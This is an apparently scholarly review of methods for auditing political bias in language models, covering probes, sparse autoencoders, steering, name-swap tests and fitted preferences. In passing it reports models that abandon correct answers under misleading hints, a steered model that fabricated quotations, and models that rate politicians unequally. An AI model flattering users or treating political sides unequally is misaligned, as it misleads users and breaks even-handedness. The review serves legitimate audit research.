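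A politician's name adds information about that politician's ideology to the model's activations, whatever the model is doing with the name. This can mislead an auditor who scores news summaries. A summary that mentions six Republicans and two Democrats could get a conservative score because of who was in the news.

Pictures have a similar effect. Zhang (2026), in a University of Chicago thesis also called *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, used Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts images, and applied a probe trained on lawmakers' names to the official portraits of 550 members of Congress. The correlation between a portrait's average score and the member's DW-NOMINATE score was 0.54. The model may recognise some of the faces, as Zhang suggests, or it may pick up on age, sex, ethnicity and dress, which differ between the parties' delegations. Either way, a conservative score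 for a Republican's portrait does not show that the model itself has become more conservative.

### Mistral's conservative readings and liberal opinions

Kim and colleagues also had the models write essays on disputed issues and applied the lawmaker probes after every token, which is a word or a piece of one. In Mistral's essay on abortion, the reading was liberal during a passage on a woman's right to decide about her own body and conservative during a passage that called abortion the termination of a human life. They saw similar patterns in other essays but left a systematic test to future work.

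The essay presented both sides, and the reading shifted to match the side being presented at each point in the text. An average over the whole essay therefore depends on how much space each side gets and how partisan the wording is.

An appendix reports such averages for three models. Each model wrote 90 essays, ten on each of nine topics, in response to neutral requests such as "Summarize the debate on" immigration. The average readings across tokens were 0.143 for Mistral, 0.054 for Llama 2 and 0.048 for Vicuna, where positive means conservative. Kim and colleagues say the results possibly indicate a conservative skew in Mistral.

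Elsewhere in the same study, Mistral sounds liberal. For an experiment on steering, the researchers needed some unsteered texts as a baseline. They asked for a statement on each of the nine issues and began the answer with "I believe that". GPT-4o rated the political slant of these texts, 54 per model, on a scale from 1 to 7. All three models' averages fell on the liberal side of the midpoint. (The published rating prompt has 7 as "strongly liberal", while the results treat high numbers as conservative. The results must have the scale the right way round, since the texts with the higher ratings include one that defends the "biblical definition of marriage".)

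An auditor with only the probe readings might report that Mistral leans right, while one with only the ratings would report that it leans left. The two measurements were made on different texts, so they don't necessarily conflict. A model could give conservative arguments slightly more room when it summarises a debate and still give a liberal opinion when the prompt forces it to state one.

The probe's zero is also arbitrary. All 552 training prompts were identical except for the name, so we can write the activation for each as x = m + d, where m is the part they share and d is what the name adds. The prediction is then

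w · x = w · m + w · d

These probes had no constant b, but w · m was the same for every lawmaker and could serve as one. Fitting the probe adjusts w · m so that the predictions are roughly centred on Congress. An essay on gun control has a different shared part, m′, so its readings shift by w · m′ − w · m. This shift may be unrelated to politics. All three models had positive averages, which could reflect such a shift or a real skew. Essays on cookery by the same models would help to distinguish the two, as the recipes did for the invented Model A.

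Mistral's lead over the other two models is also smaller than it looks, because its readings varied almost twice as much from token to token, with a standard deviation of 0.649 compared with about 0.35 for the others. Divided by each model's standard deviation, the averages are 0.22 for Mistral, 0.15 for Llama 2 and 0.13 for Vicuna.

The auditor should trust the ratings, within their limits. On a sample of 21 texts by Llama 2, GPT-4o agreed closely with the average of ten human raters, some from each party and some from neither, with an intraclass correlation of 0.91. This check was small and covered only one model, but it compared the ratings with what people can see in the text. The probe readings of the essays had no such check. The ratings support the claim that these models sounded slightly liberal when they had to state an opinion. They are little evidence of how the models summarise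 a debate, and whether Mistral's summaries skew conservative remains an open question. Rating the 90 essays and probing the 54 statements would have shown whether the two methods disagree about the same text.

### From a map to a lean

Even a well-calibrated probe would not show by itself that the model has a political leaning. The lawmaker probes learned what activations look like when a model is about to write as someone like Elizabeth Warren or Rand Paul, so they capture how the model represents other people's politics. Using them to infer the model's own leaning requires assuming that their output reflects that leaning when the model is not writing as anyone in particular.

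Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, give a reason to doubt this. They built a liberal–conservative axis in Llama 3.1 8B by averaging the differences in activations between ten pairs of opposite terms. They built a good–bad axis in the same way and measured where 9,493 common words fell on both. With no system prompt, a word's position on one axis was unrelated to its position on the other (r = 0.02). When the system prompt was "Respond as an American liberal Democrat", words on the liberal side tended to fall on the good side too (r = 0.75). A prompt to respond as a conservative Republican produced an equally strong pattern in the opposite direction.

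Without a system prompt, then, the model's political map did not represent either side as the good one. But when Kozlowski and colleagues presented the model with contested claims under the same condition, it tended to endorse liberal positions and challenge conservative ones. Someone auditing only the map would have missed the liberal lean in the model's answers.

Other internal measurements did agree with the answers. The researchers trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, using uncontroversial facts from Wikipedia, and then applied them to contested political claims. With no system prompt, the probes classified most of the liberal claims as true. This seems to be better evidence of a political lean than a partisan score is, but it could again reflect differences in the claims' accuracy. One of the conservative claims, for example, was that massive fraud occurred in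 the 2020 election, which a good truth probe should reject.

This problem affects moral questions less, and the readings on those questions depended heavily on the persona. The same probes for moral acceptability gave the same contested conservative actions a median probability of 3 to 21 per cent under the liberal persona and 67 to 97 per cent under the conservative one. An auditor therefore has to test a chatbot with the system prompt its users get, since a different prompt could reverse the result.

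### Economic and social politics on one line

A single left-right scale also combines positions on separate issues, which don't always go together. Members of Congress mostly vote with their party on both taxes and abortion, so a direction fitted to their scores is unlikely to separate the two issues. If a model's answers are well to the left on taxes and equally far to the right on policing, its average partisan score can be zero, and an auditor relying on that average would miss both biases.

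In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate political disputes into four dimensions: economic (equality versus market), diplomatic (globe versus nation), civil (liberty versus authority) and social (progress versus tradition). They had GPT-4o write left-leaning and right-leaning statements about events from 970 news headlines, and derived directions for each dimension from the activations of eight models with up to 8 billion parameters.

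Some of the directions overlapped heavily. In layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, the left-wing direction for economic equality had a similarity of 0.85 with the right-wing direction for state authority. (Identical directions have a similarity of 1 and unrelated ones have 0.) By layer 28, the similarity between the two had fallen to −0.17.

The early-layer figure of 0.85 is less alarming than it seems, because the method behind it picks the direction in which the differences between paired statements vary most. In an early layer, that direction may well be something other than politics, since Hu and colleagues found that left and right statements have almost overlapping activations there. The best lawmaker probes were in layers 15, 16 and 24, where there may already be less confusion.

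The test on new material is better evidence. A probe trained on a single left-right axis did reasonably well on held-out statements from the same dataset. It became less accurate on statements based on a political questionnaire and a media-bias website, while the four specialised probes remained accurate. Auditors nearly always face the second situation, because a chatbot's answers don't come from the dataset used to train the probe. The obvious remedy is to use several directions, but each then needs its own neutral point.

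### Europe, and larger models

Nourji tested the method on 695 members of the European Parliament of 1999 to 2004, who came from 15 countries, using ideology scores computed from roll-call votes in the same way as DW-NOMINATE. The best heads reached 0.415 in Llama 2, 0.667 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.458 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Probes for the US Congresses of the same period reached between 0.798 and 0.874, so the age of the data doesn't explain the lower European results. Nourji suggests that the models were trained on less English text about members of the European Parliament, or that the Parliament's left-right dimension doesn't match the American one.

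The heads that best predicted American scores were largely the ones that best predicted European scores, with a correlation of 0.85 to 0.92 between the two rankings. But Nourji fitted new probes for Europe, and these may use different directions within the same heads.

Kim and colleagues applied Llama 2's probes for American lawmakers to 411 political parties around the world. The probes' predictions had a correlation of 0.531 with an established left-right measure based on party manifestos. The correlation was above 0.9 in Australia and New Zealand but negative in some other countries, where an auditor who relied on these probes would tend to reverse left and right.

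Most of these models are small, and Llama 2 dates from 2023, but the basic finding has held up in newer models of similar size. Nourji's 0.881 for Llama 3.1 8B is slightly better than the result for any single head in the original study. Kozlowski and colleagues tested the largest models, in a set of eight ranging from 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. The liberal and conservative personas changed the relations among 33 axes, such as soft–hard and collective–individual, in similar ways across the models, with an average correlation of 0.84 between pairs of models. This suggests that larger models organise politics in a similar way to smaller ones, but it doesn't show whether they place individual lawmakers more precisely.

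Any lean measured in a 7B model is less likely to carry over to a larger one. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues found in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* that larger models gave more left-libertarian answers than smaller ones. An auditor would have to repeat the measurements on the model people use, and for most commercial chatbots only the developer has access to the activations.

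## One model's partisan direction before and after alignment training

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam trained a probe on how politicians write, rather than on how they vote, as Kim and colleagues did. *The Neutral Mask* uses that probe to compare Llama 3.1 8B before and after alignment training. It examines whether a model that gives balanced answers is also balanced internally, which is what an auditor of a commercial chatbot would most like to know. The instruct model's average partisan score was on the Republican side of zero, but Tam's own calculations show that this is a poor reason to call the model Republican. The calculations give much weaker support to Tam's larger claim that alignment training disconnects a model's partisan structure from its writing without removing it.

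### A probe trained on tweets

Tam fed the 190,491 congressional tweets to the instruct model, recorded the running total of activations at every layer, and trained a linear probe on each. The later experiments use the probe at layer 18 of 32.

Tam describes this probe with two statistics. The first is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a random Republican tweet gets a higher score than a random Democratic one. A useless probe has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. In five-fold cross-validation, where each fifth of the data is scored by a probe that learned from the other four fifths, the AUC was 0.935. (Tam also gives 0.945 for the direction used in the experiments.) The second statistic, Cohen's d, measures how far apart the two parties are relative to the spread within each:

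d = (average Republican score − average Democratic score) / standard deviation within a party

Here d was 1.94, which is a wide separation with some overlap.

The model's direct answers were correct only 64.4 per cent of the time. Part of the gap between this figure and the probe's AUC comes from the difference in scoring. As a rough estimate, if each party's scores form a bell curve, the curves are equally wide and the parties have equally many tweets, a probe that had to name a party for every tweet would be right with probability Φ(d/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For d = 1.94 this is 83 per cent. Working back from the AUC instead gives 86 per cent, because the real scores don't form perfect bell curves. A fair comparison therefore gives a gap of about 20 points rather than almost 30.

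The probe was also trained on about 152,000 labelled tweets in each round, and a single question gives the model nothing comparable. There are some 350 tweets per member of Congress, so if a member's tweets appear in both the training and test sets, the probe can learn personal habits and slogans as well as partisanship. It would help to know how well a classifier does with word counts alone. If it scored close to 0.935, the probe's success would mostly mean that the activations preserve the tweet's words.

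Whatever remains of the gap isn't hidden bias, because it could be equally large whichever party the model favours, or if it favours neither.

To find out what the direction consists of, Tam trained sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features. The first versions penalised the strength of the features but weren't sparse, because more than 27,000 features were active on the average input. Tam switched to the TopK design from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which keeps the k strongest features for each activation and sets the others to zero. With k = 64, a probe that used only the features had an AUC of 0.911 at layer 18, so the features captured most but not all of the partisan information.

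Some of the features had obvious political content. The 30 tweets that activated feature 9036 most strongly were all Republican and attacked the administration over tax collection, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy. The top 30 for feature 19268 were all Democratic and concerned voting rights and democracy. Feature 7612 responded to angry rhetoric from both parties.

### Balanced text with a Republican score

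Tam gave 84 prompts to the base model and the instruct model and projected both models' activations onto the same layer-18 direction. The base model's scores ranged from −0.5 to 1.253, while the instruct model's ranged only from −0.011 to 0.388, with a mean of 0.169. The instruct model's text was balanced throughout.

A careless auditor could make these results look damning. The 84 scores range from −0.011 to 0.388 and average 0.169. Their standard deviation therefore cannot exceed about 0.2, which puts the mean at least seven standard errors from zero. The auditor could report, without making a calculation error, that the model has a highly significant Republican lean, and might add that alignment training has taught it to conceal this.

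The mistake is assuming that a neutral text would score zero. A significance test can show that the average score differs from zero, but it doesn't test that assumption.

### Taking 0.169 apart

The sparse autoencoder makes it possible to see where the score comes from. Projecting its constant, its features and the leftover error e onto the partisan direction w splits the score into the same parts:

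w · h = w · d₀ + [z₁(w · d₁) + … + zₘ(w · dₘ)] + w · e

Averaged over the 84 prompts, Tam's figures are:

| Part of the score | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Constant term | 0.114 |
| About 34 features pushing towards Republican | 0.232 |
| About 30 features pushing towards Democratic | −0.191 |
| Error | 0.013 |
| Mean partisan score | 0.169 |

(The parts add up to 0.168 because of rounding.) The features' opposing contributions nearly cancel, leaving 0.041. The constant accounts for 68 per cent of the score. With this autoencoder, it adds the same 0.114 to the score of every text, whether a recipe or a party manifesto.

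Tam interprets the constant as the place where congressional tweets fall on the partisan axis, since the autoencoder learned from those tweets, and says that the decomposition can't reveal whether policy, style or the partisan make-up of Congress put it there. This is roughly right. Training starts the constant at a central point of the data and then adjusts it. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, point out that for a fixed encoder (the part that chooses the features and their strengths), finding the best constant and feature directions is an ordinary least-squares problem. The constant then behaves like the intercept of a regression:

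constant = average activation − average contribution of the features

The constant, 0.114, equals the average tweet's score only if the features' contributions average to zero across the tweets. If they averaged −0.064, for example, the average score would be 0.05.

The constant makes up two thirds of the lean, but this doesn't show that those two thirds are an artefact and only the remaining third is real. If alignment training had produced a strongly Republican model with a mean score of 1, the constant would still contribute 0.114 to that score and everything else 0.886. The constant is part of every model's score, partisan or not, so its presence isn't evidence that a model is even-handed. Subtracting it moves the neutral point from zero to a value determined by congressional tweets, which nobody has shown to be neutral either.

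The instruct model's own score on nonpolitical text is a better neutral point, as with Model A's recipes. Tam's prompts include at least one suitable request, about the best way to cook a steak. If many such prompts also averaged 0.169, the offset would be zero, indicating no lean. If they averaged 0.05, the offset would be 0.119, and the auditor would have to look for its cause in how the model treats politics.

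### Feature 32143 and formal prose

Of what remains, feature 32143 contributed the most on 83 of the 84 prompts, all except the steak prompt. Its strength averaged 1.2 and its alignment with the partisan direction is 0.027, so it added an average of 1.2 × 0.027 ≈ 0.032 to the score.

Tam inspected the 20 tweets that most activate the feature. They covered the January 6 inquiry, the withdrawal from Afghanistan, civil rights, Hamas, fentanyl and much else, but they shared a format of numbered items, lettered sub-points, citations and statistics. Republicans wrote 18 of them. Tam concludes that the feature represents a formal, structured style. Alignment training teaches the model to write in this style, which happened to be more common among Republicans in the tweets. The invented Model A got its Republican score the same way.

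The explanation is plausible because a feature that tracked a policy would be strong on some subjects and absent on others, whereas this one stayed between 0.9 and 1.6. Still, the top 20 tweets show only what activates the feature most, and several of their subjects were favourite Republican topics at the time. A direct test would be to prompt the model for the same answers in casual prose, without lists or statistics. If the feature tracks style, it should weaken even though the political content is unchanged.

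Tam also reports that feature 32143 accounts for 79.4 per cent of the features' total contribution. This overstates its dominance, because the total is what remains after large contributions in opposite directions cancel. The feature's contribution of 0.032 is 14 per cent of the contributions towards Republican and less than 8 per cent of the contributions in both directions combined. The other 63 active features could still carry a lot of political content, as long as their contributions towards each party balance.

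It is also uncertain whether a second autoencoder would find this feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same part of Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random starting weights, and only 30 per cent of the features matched. TopK autoencoders were less consistent than an older design. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, also used TopK with k = 64, on Llama 3.1 8B, and found that on average 56 per cent of the 50 most important features reappeared in another run. They attribute much of the inconsistency among important features to a few enormous activations. In Llama these occur mainly at the first position in a text, and Tam's data appear to come from the last position of each tweet, so this problem may be small here.

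*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) is more reassuring. It found that the features that reappeared after retraining carried most of the useful signal, while the others had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns. Feature 32143 is not rare in the instruct model's activations, which is a mild reason to expect it to reappear. Retraining the autoencoder a few times would show whether it does, and how much the constant's 68 per cent varies. Until someone does this, it is sensible to follow Paulo and Belrose in treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activations, but not necessarily the way the model divides them.

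### Steering one feature at a time

Tam also tested whether partisan features affect writing the same way before and after alignment training. While each model wrote, Tam added one direction at a time, scaled to length one, to the layer-18 activation at strengths of −6, −3, 0, 3 and 6. The six directions were those of two policy features, three style features and, for comparison, the whole probe direction. Each model wrote one output for every combination of direction, strength and 12 prompts, or 360 in total.

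| Direction | Tam's label | Change in partisan score at strength 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole probe direction | Comparison | 12.00 |
| Feature 9036 | Policy: anti-Biden rhetoric | 1.46 |
| Feature 19268 | Policy: progressive advocacy | −1.28 |
| Feature 25717 | Style: energy, taxes, spending | 1.29 |
| Feature 9202 | Style: institutional voice | −1.16 |
| Feature 32143 | Style: formal discourse | 0.44 |

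The scores changed by the same amounts in both models because adding αv to an activation changes its projection onto w by α(v · w), which doesn't depend on the model. Tam takes this as a sign that alignment training left the representation intact, but a network with random weights would have shown the same changes.

The numbers are also larger than they should be. A push of strength 6 along the probe's own direction should change the score by 6, but it changes it by 12. For feature 32143, an alignment of 0.027 implies a change of 0.16, but Tam reports 0.44. Differences in scaling may explain this, and they don't affect the comparison of the texts, but an auditor would have to resolve them before setting a threshold for acceptable scores.

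In the table, two of the three style features are nearly as closely aligned with the axis as the policy features are, which suggests that the "partisan" direction partly reflects style. The labels are also imprecise. "Energy, taxes, spending" sounds like policy, and feature 19268 was labeled voting rights in the first study but progressive advocacy in the second.

Tam gave both models the prompt "DEI programs in the federal government are", where DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion. When pushed along feature 9036, the base model produced text that called the programmes "a joke" and complained that they were all about race. When pushed along feature 19268, it produced text that called them a moral imperative. The instruct model's text described the programmes' purpose in neutral official language both times. On abortion, with a push along the progressive feature, the base model's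 text argued that access is a right and attacked the ban on federal funding, while the instruct model's text called the subject highly debated and complex. Pushing did not make either model's advice on steak political.

### Cut off, or harder to move?

Tam's examples suggest that the instruct model is much harder to steer. Tam goes further and concludes that alignment training "severs the causal pathway" from partisan directions to text, but some of the paper's own results count against this.

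On the DEI prompt, for example, the instruct model mentioned "historical and systemic barriers" that have held back marginalised groups when it was pushed in the progressive direction. Under the anti-Biden push, it described a work environment that respects employees' differences. Tam acknowledges a subtle shift in framing, which is what one would expect from a weakened connection.

The first study is a bigger problem for the idea that the partisan direction cannot affect the model's text. In that study, pushing the instruct model along the whole direction, at the same layer, reversed its stance on some issues and even made it fabricate quotations.

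The two results may differ because the pushes differed in size. In the table, the whole direction changes the score about eight times as much as feature 9036 does at the same strength. Perhaps the instruct model's output changes only when the push is large. One could test this by gradually raising the strength in both models and recording where readers first notice a slant. If the instruct model needs, say, three times the push, then alignment training has made it more resistant, and "disconnected" is the wrong word.

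The instruct model's resistance to steering might also have little to do with politics. An instruct model begins and organises its answers in consistent ways, so it may be harder to steer in any direction. Steering both models towards sport or cheerfulness would show whether partisan features are a special case. There was also only one output per combination, so some of the base model's dramatic output may be ordinary variation. A base model trained on so much internet text could well call DEI programmes a joke without steering. Several outputs at strength zero would show how often it does.

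Tam's other evidence for the disconnection is that five policy features, including 9036 and 19268, were occasionally active in the base model but never in the instruct model. But these features come from a dictionary built from congressional tweets. An encyclopaedic paragraph on abortion doesn't resemble a tweet attacking the president, so the difference in genre alone could explain why the features were inactive. TopK also sets every feature outside the strongest 64 to zero, so "inactive" includes features that were present but weak.

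A simple experiment to separate genre from disconnection would be to have the instruct model write an angry Republican tweet about immigration and check whether the five features become active. If they do and the tweet is partisan, it is unlikely that training has cut the pathway. The model would instead seem to use these features when a request calls for them and write like an encyclopaedia otherwise. There is some reason to expect this, because Kozlowski and colleagues found that a one-line persona prompt rearranged Llama 3.1 8B's political associations.

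### An axis borrowed from the instruct model

Tam trained the probe on the instruct model's activations and used the same axis to score the base model. This further weakens the before-and-after comparison, which is fair only if left and right lie along roughly the same axis in both models.

Some directions survive alignment training. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found very similar directions for true and false statements. For statements about cities, a truth probe trained on the base model classified the instruct model's activations correctly 95.9 per cent of the time, compared with 94.7 per cent for a probe trained on the instruct model. The direction for refusing harmful requests differed between the two models. Ablating the instruct model's own refusal direction cut its refusals from 98 per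 cent to 1 per cent, while ablating the direction found in the base model left them at 95 per cent.

A direction can also be nearly absent before alignment training. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, studied models that abandon a correct answer because of a misleading hint in the prompt, such as a user's wrong guess. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B did this on 11 questions and the instruct version on about 5,950. The researchers used labels from the instruct model's behaviour to learn a separate direction from the base model's activations. In four of the five model families, the average similarity between the base and instruct directions was 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where identical directions score 1.

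A model's partisan direction is probably more like its truth direction than its refusal direction, since the model learns about parties and their positions well before alignment training. Tam's steering results offer some support, because features from the instruct model shifted the base model's text as expected. But this only shows that those features have political effects in the base model. Du and colleagues found that the instruct model's refusal direction also worked in the base model, even though the base model's own refusal direction was quite different. A direction can therefore steer a model well and still be the wrong one to measure it with.

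Training a second probe on the base model's activations for the same tweets would test whether Tam's ranges are comparable. They are if the second probe separates the parties about as well as the first and points in the same direction. If it points in a different direction, the base model's range of −0.5 to 1.253 may understate how much its politics varied from prompt to prompt, or may reflect something else.

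Gupta and colleagues also gave both versions of a model exactly the same characters, so that only the weights differed. Instruct models normally receive prompts in a standard chat format, which makes every prompt end with the same few tokens. This shared ending alone could bring the scores closer together, and a researcher might mistake the narrower range for an effect of training.

It is also unclear which part of the training is responsible. Tam credits reinforcement learning from human feedback, but an instruct model has usually been through supervised training first, in which it imitates example answers. In OLMo 2, whose developers released its intermediate versions, Gupta and colleagues found that most of the change in susceptibility to hints came at the supervised stage, where the share of questions on which the model gave in rose from 5.3 to 57.7 per cent. The same may be true of political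 neutrality. Researchers could check this using a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had received only supervised training, which Du and colleagues worked with.

Tam's finding of a narrower range of scores comes from one 8B model, and Tam acknowledges that a single model can't establish what alignment training does in general. The effects of training can differ between models. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B gave in to hints more often than the instruct version, reversing the pattern in the other four model families. Training also doesn't always move a model's politics towards the middle. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports questions on which instruction tuning reversed the direction of Llama models' measured bias. The clearest case was a question about state security, on which the tuned versions with 70 and 405 billion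 parameters were strongly biased in one direction, though a general tendency to answer "no" might explain part of that result.

### Functional and structural neutrality

Tam calls a model functionally neutral if its output is balanced, and structurally neutral if its representations have no partisan structure. In Tam's account, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is only functionally neutral. Tam describes its neutrality as a mask, since the model still has partisan structure and its output could become unbalanced.

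The distinction is useful, but structural neutrality in this sense is a bad goal for a chatbot, which has to know both sides' arguments to write op-eds for Ann and Bob. Equal treatment is the better internal standard, and a model can meet it while representing the parties in great detail. Neither the probe's accuracy nor the 0.169 figure measures equal treatment.

Functional neutrality also depends on the test. The instruct model was balanced on Tam's 84 prompts, but Llama 3.1 8B leaned liberal on Kozlowski and colleagues' contested claims, the opposite of what one would expect from the partisan score.

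Tam mainly worries that the model's balance is fragile. The features' pushes towards each party almost cancel, so if the model infers during a conversation that its user is a Republican, a few extra features might shift the balance, and its answers might shift too. This is hard to reconcile with the steering result. Removing every push towards the Democratic side would raise the score by 0.191, but steering along feature 9036 raised it by 1.46 and the instruct model still didn't write partisan text. Shifting the balance is therefore harmless unless small changes in the score affect the writing, which would mean that training has not severed the pathway.

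Models adapt to their users' politics, as Törnberg and Schimmel found with users who declared themselves conservative, but nobody has shown that the adaptation depends on this direction. An auditor could check by letting a user's party emerge over a long conversation and recording how far the partisan score moves. The auditor could then shift the model's activations along the direction by the same amount in a conversation with an anonymous user, and see whether the answers change in the same way.

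## Political figures: favour in answers and favour in activations

Favour is easier to test with people than with ideologies, because an auditor can change only the name in a text. Researchers have done this with well over a thousand politicians, and the models they tested treated right-wing politicians somewhat worse. Almost all of this evidence comes from models' answers, and no published study appears to have measured whether a model's activations favour particular politicians.

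### Swapping names in the same sentence

In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into each of 450 sentences from European news coverage. Seven models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B, classified each sentence as negative, neutral or positive about the person. For example, the classification of "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict" should be the same whoever X is. The researchers excluded sentences that a swap would make false, wrote male and female versions, and ran the test in English, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. This produced nearly 25 million classifications.

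On average, the models were more positive about left-wing, centre-left and centrist politicians than about right-wing and far-right ones. The bias was stronger in the larger models and in the three Western European languages. (The significance tests for GPT-4o-mini have identical results in English and Chinese to four decimal places, so one set is probably a copying error.)

The scores for individuals ran from +0.14 for Giovanni Falcone, an Italian judge who fought organised crime, to −0.81 for Adolf Hitler. Marine Le Pen scored −0.28 and Donald Trump −0.23. Hitler's score shows that the test picks up reputation. The test sentence contains everything a model needs to answer correctly, so a model that lets a politician's reputation change its answer is making an error, even when the reputation is as deserved as Hitler's. This makes the test better evidence of unequal treatment than asking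 a model what it thinks of Trump.

To check whether the names themselves caused the difference between political sides, the researchers had GPT-4 invent a counterpart for each politician with the same gender, birth year and country. Most of the difference disappeared with the invented names, but women's names still scored slightly higher than men's, and several of the lowest-scoring counterparts were named Vladimir.

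A larger follow-up gives the size of the gap. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, used 984 politicians, 16 open-weight models and about 4,000 artificial sentences. The tasks were to classify sentiment, leadership, policy intent and misconduct. They standardised each score against all the politicians in the same sentence:

bias = (politician's score − average score) / standard deviation

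Politicians from the left to the centre averaged 0.040, and right-wing and far-right politicians averaged −0.052. The gap of 0.092 is less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so a user would find it hard to notice in any single answer. The study is also right to call the gap large, with a Cohen's d of 0.96, because that figure is based on the politicians' averages over thousands of answers, which vary much less than single answers do.

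Women scored 0.094 higher than men, a gap about as large as the political one. In this dataset, women make up 23 per cent of the politicians from the left to the centre and 13 per cent of those on the right and far right. If gender has the same effect on both sides, it explains 0.094 × (0.235 − 0.126) ≈ 0.010 of the political gap, or about a ninth.

The gap also depended on the task. Far-right politicians did much worse than others when models classified their policy intent, but slightly better when models classified leadership. The study reports that instruct models are less biased than base models (an average magnitude of 0.346 versus 0.432). But it gives the same two figures for how much bias varies between languages, so at least one of the comparisons is probably wrong.

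*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) attributed the same parliamentary motion to different parties, rather than different people, and recorded how the models' votes changed. GPT-4o-mini was strongly biased against right-wing parties in all three countries studied, while NorskGPT was biased against both a far-left and a centre-right party. Some of these changes in votes may be reasonable, since a motion's sponsor can indicate its purpose.

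### An internal claim based on answers

In their 2025 name-swap study, Elbouanani and colleagues also conclude that language models have an internal representation of political figures. For each politician, they listed the sentiments the models had predicted across all the sentences, then compared the lists using cosine similarity. The lists for the Spanish and German socialist leaders Pedro Sánchez and Olaf Scholz had a similarity of 0.92, and those for Joe Biden and Kamala Harris had a similarity of 0.90.

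The evidence for the claim is that some pairs are less similar than others, in a pattern that roughly separates leaders of liberal democracies from authoritarian ones. The high figures themselves are not evidence for it, because a model that ignored names would produce identical lists for everyone, giving every pair a similarity of 1.

Only the name changes from one prompt to the next, so the bias must come from information the models store about these people. But the answers can't show what that information is. A model might represent Le Pen as bad, as someone newspapers usually criticise, or as a politician whose actions tend to have hidden motives. All three could produce the same negative answer, but they would affect a requested biography or campaign speech differently.

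### World leaders in English and Mandarin

Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, asked eight models directly to rate the leaders of 197 countries. They adapted 39 questions from public opinion surveys, such as whether the model approves of a leader's handling of the economy. The models answered on a four-point scale, which the researchers converted to scores from −1 (unfavourable) to 1 (favourable). They classed the leaders as democratic or authoritarian by their countries' systems of government.

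In English, all eight models preferred the democratic leaders. In Mandarin, all eight gave authoritarian leaders higher scores than they had in English, and the gap narrowed in six of them. Averaging the published scores over the eight models gives:

| | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian leaders | −0.07 | 0.10 |
| Democratic leaders | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Gap | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues emphasise that authoritarian leaders' scores rose in Mandarin, but democratic leaders' scores rose too, by about three fifths as much. Using Mandarin seems mainly to have made the models rate leaders in general more favourably. The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 are less reliable because those models often refused to answer.

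A gap of this kind need not be a fault. Even-handedness concerns opposing political sides and doesn't require a model to favour an elected prime minister and a dictator equally. The finding that a model can rate the same person differently in another language matters more for an audit. An auditor who measured favour only in English, from answers or activations, would not know how the model rates that person in Mandarin.

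The researchers also asked the models to name a role model from each of 222 nationalities. When the models named a political figure, they chose an authoritarian one, such as Bashar al-Assad, 36 per cent of the time in English and 42 per cent in Mandarin. The models may have taken "role model" to mean a famous person, which is another reason to measure favour in more than one way.

### Fitting preferences to choices

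In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) inferred models' preferences from a large number of forced choices between two outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and the United States adopting a carbon tax. They asked every question in both orders, because a model with no preference often picks the same letter each time. GPT-4o tended to pick A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick B. Averaging over the two orders turns a consistent choice of letter into a 50–50 split between the outcomes.

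The method assumes that the utility of each outcome x varies from one choice to the next along a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x in Φ(1) = 84 per cent of cases. A computer searches for the means and variances that best fit the observed choices. In a test with 500 outcomes and 23 models, the fitted utilities predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models', so the larger models were more consistent.

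The evidence so far comes from outputs, since the utilities only summarise the models' choices. The internal evidence comes from a single experiment, in which Mazeika and colleagues showed the models one outcome at a time and trained linear probes to predict its utility from the activations. In the larger models, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did, so the activations contained information about what the model would choose even when it was shown only one outcome.

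The experiment provides little evidence about politicians because it tested general outcomes, such as a fall in global poverty or an asteroid strike. A probe could do well on these by detecting what most people consider good or bad. The researchers also left interventions on activations to future work, so it is unknown whether the models use the information the probes found.

### An axis made of simulated politicians

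The same method can place a model among politicians. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B choose between policies while playing politicians, using prompts such as "You are Joe Biden." Phan and colleagues later took the results for 38 politicians and party platforms and found the line along which their utilities differed most. This line accounted for 76.6 per cent of the variance and had Democrats at the negative end. Phan and colleagues then had newer models choose between the same policies and placed those models on the line.

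| | Position on the axis |
|---|---|
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (simulated) | −11.6 |
| Joe Biden (simulated) | −9.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | −8.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | −8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −5.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3.0 |
| Mitt Romney (simulated) | 9.5 |
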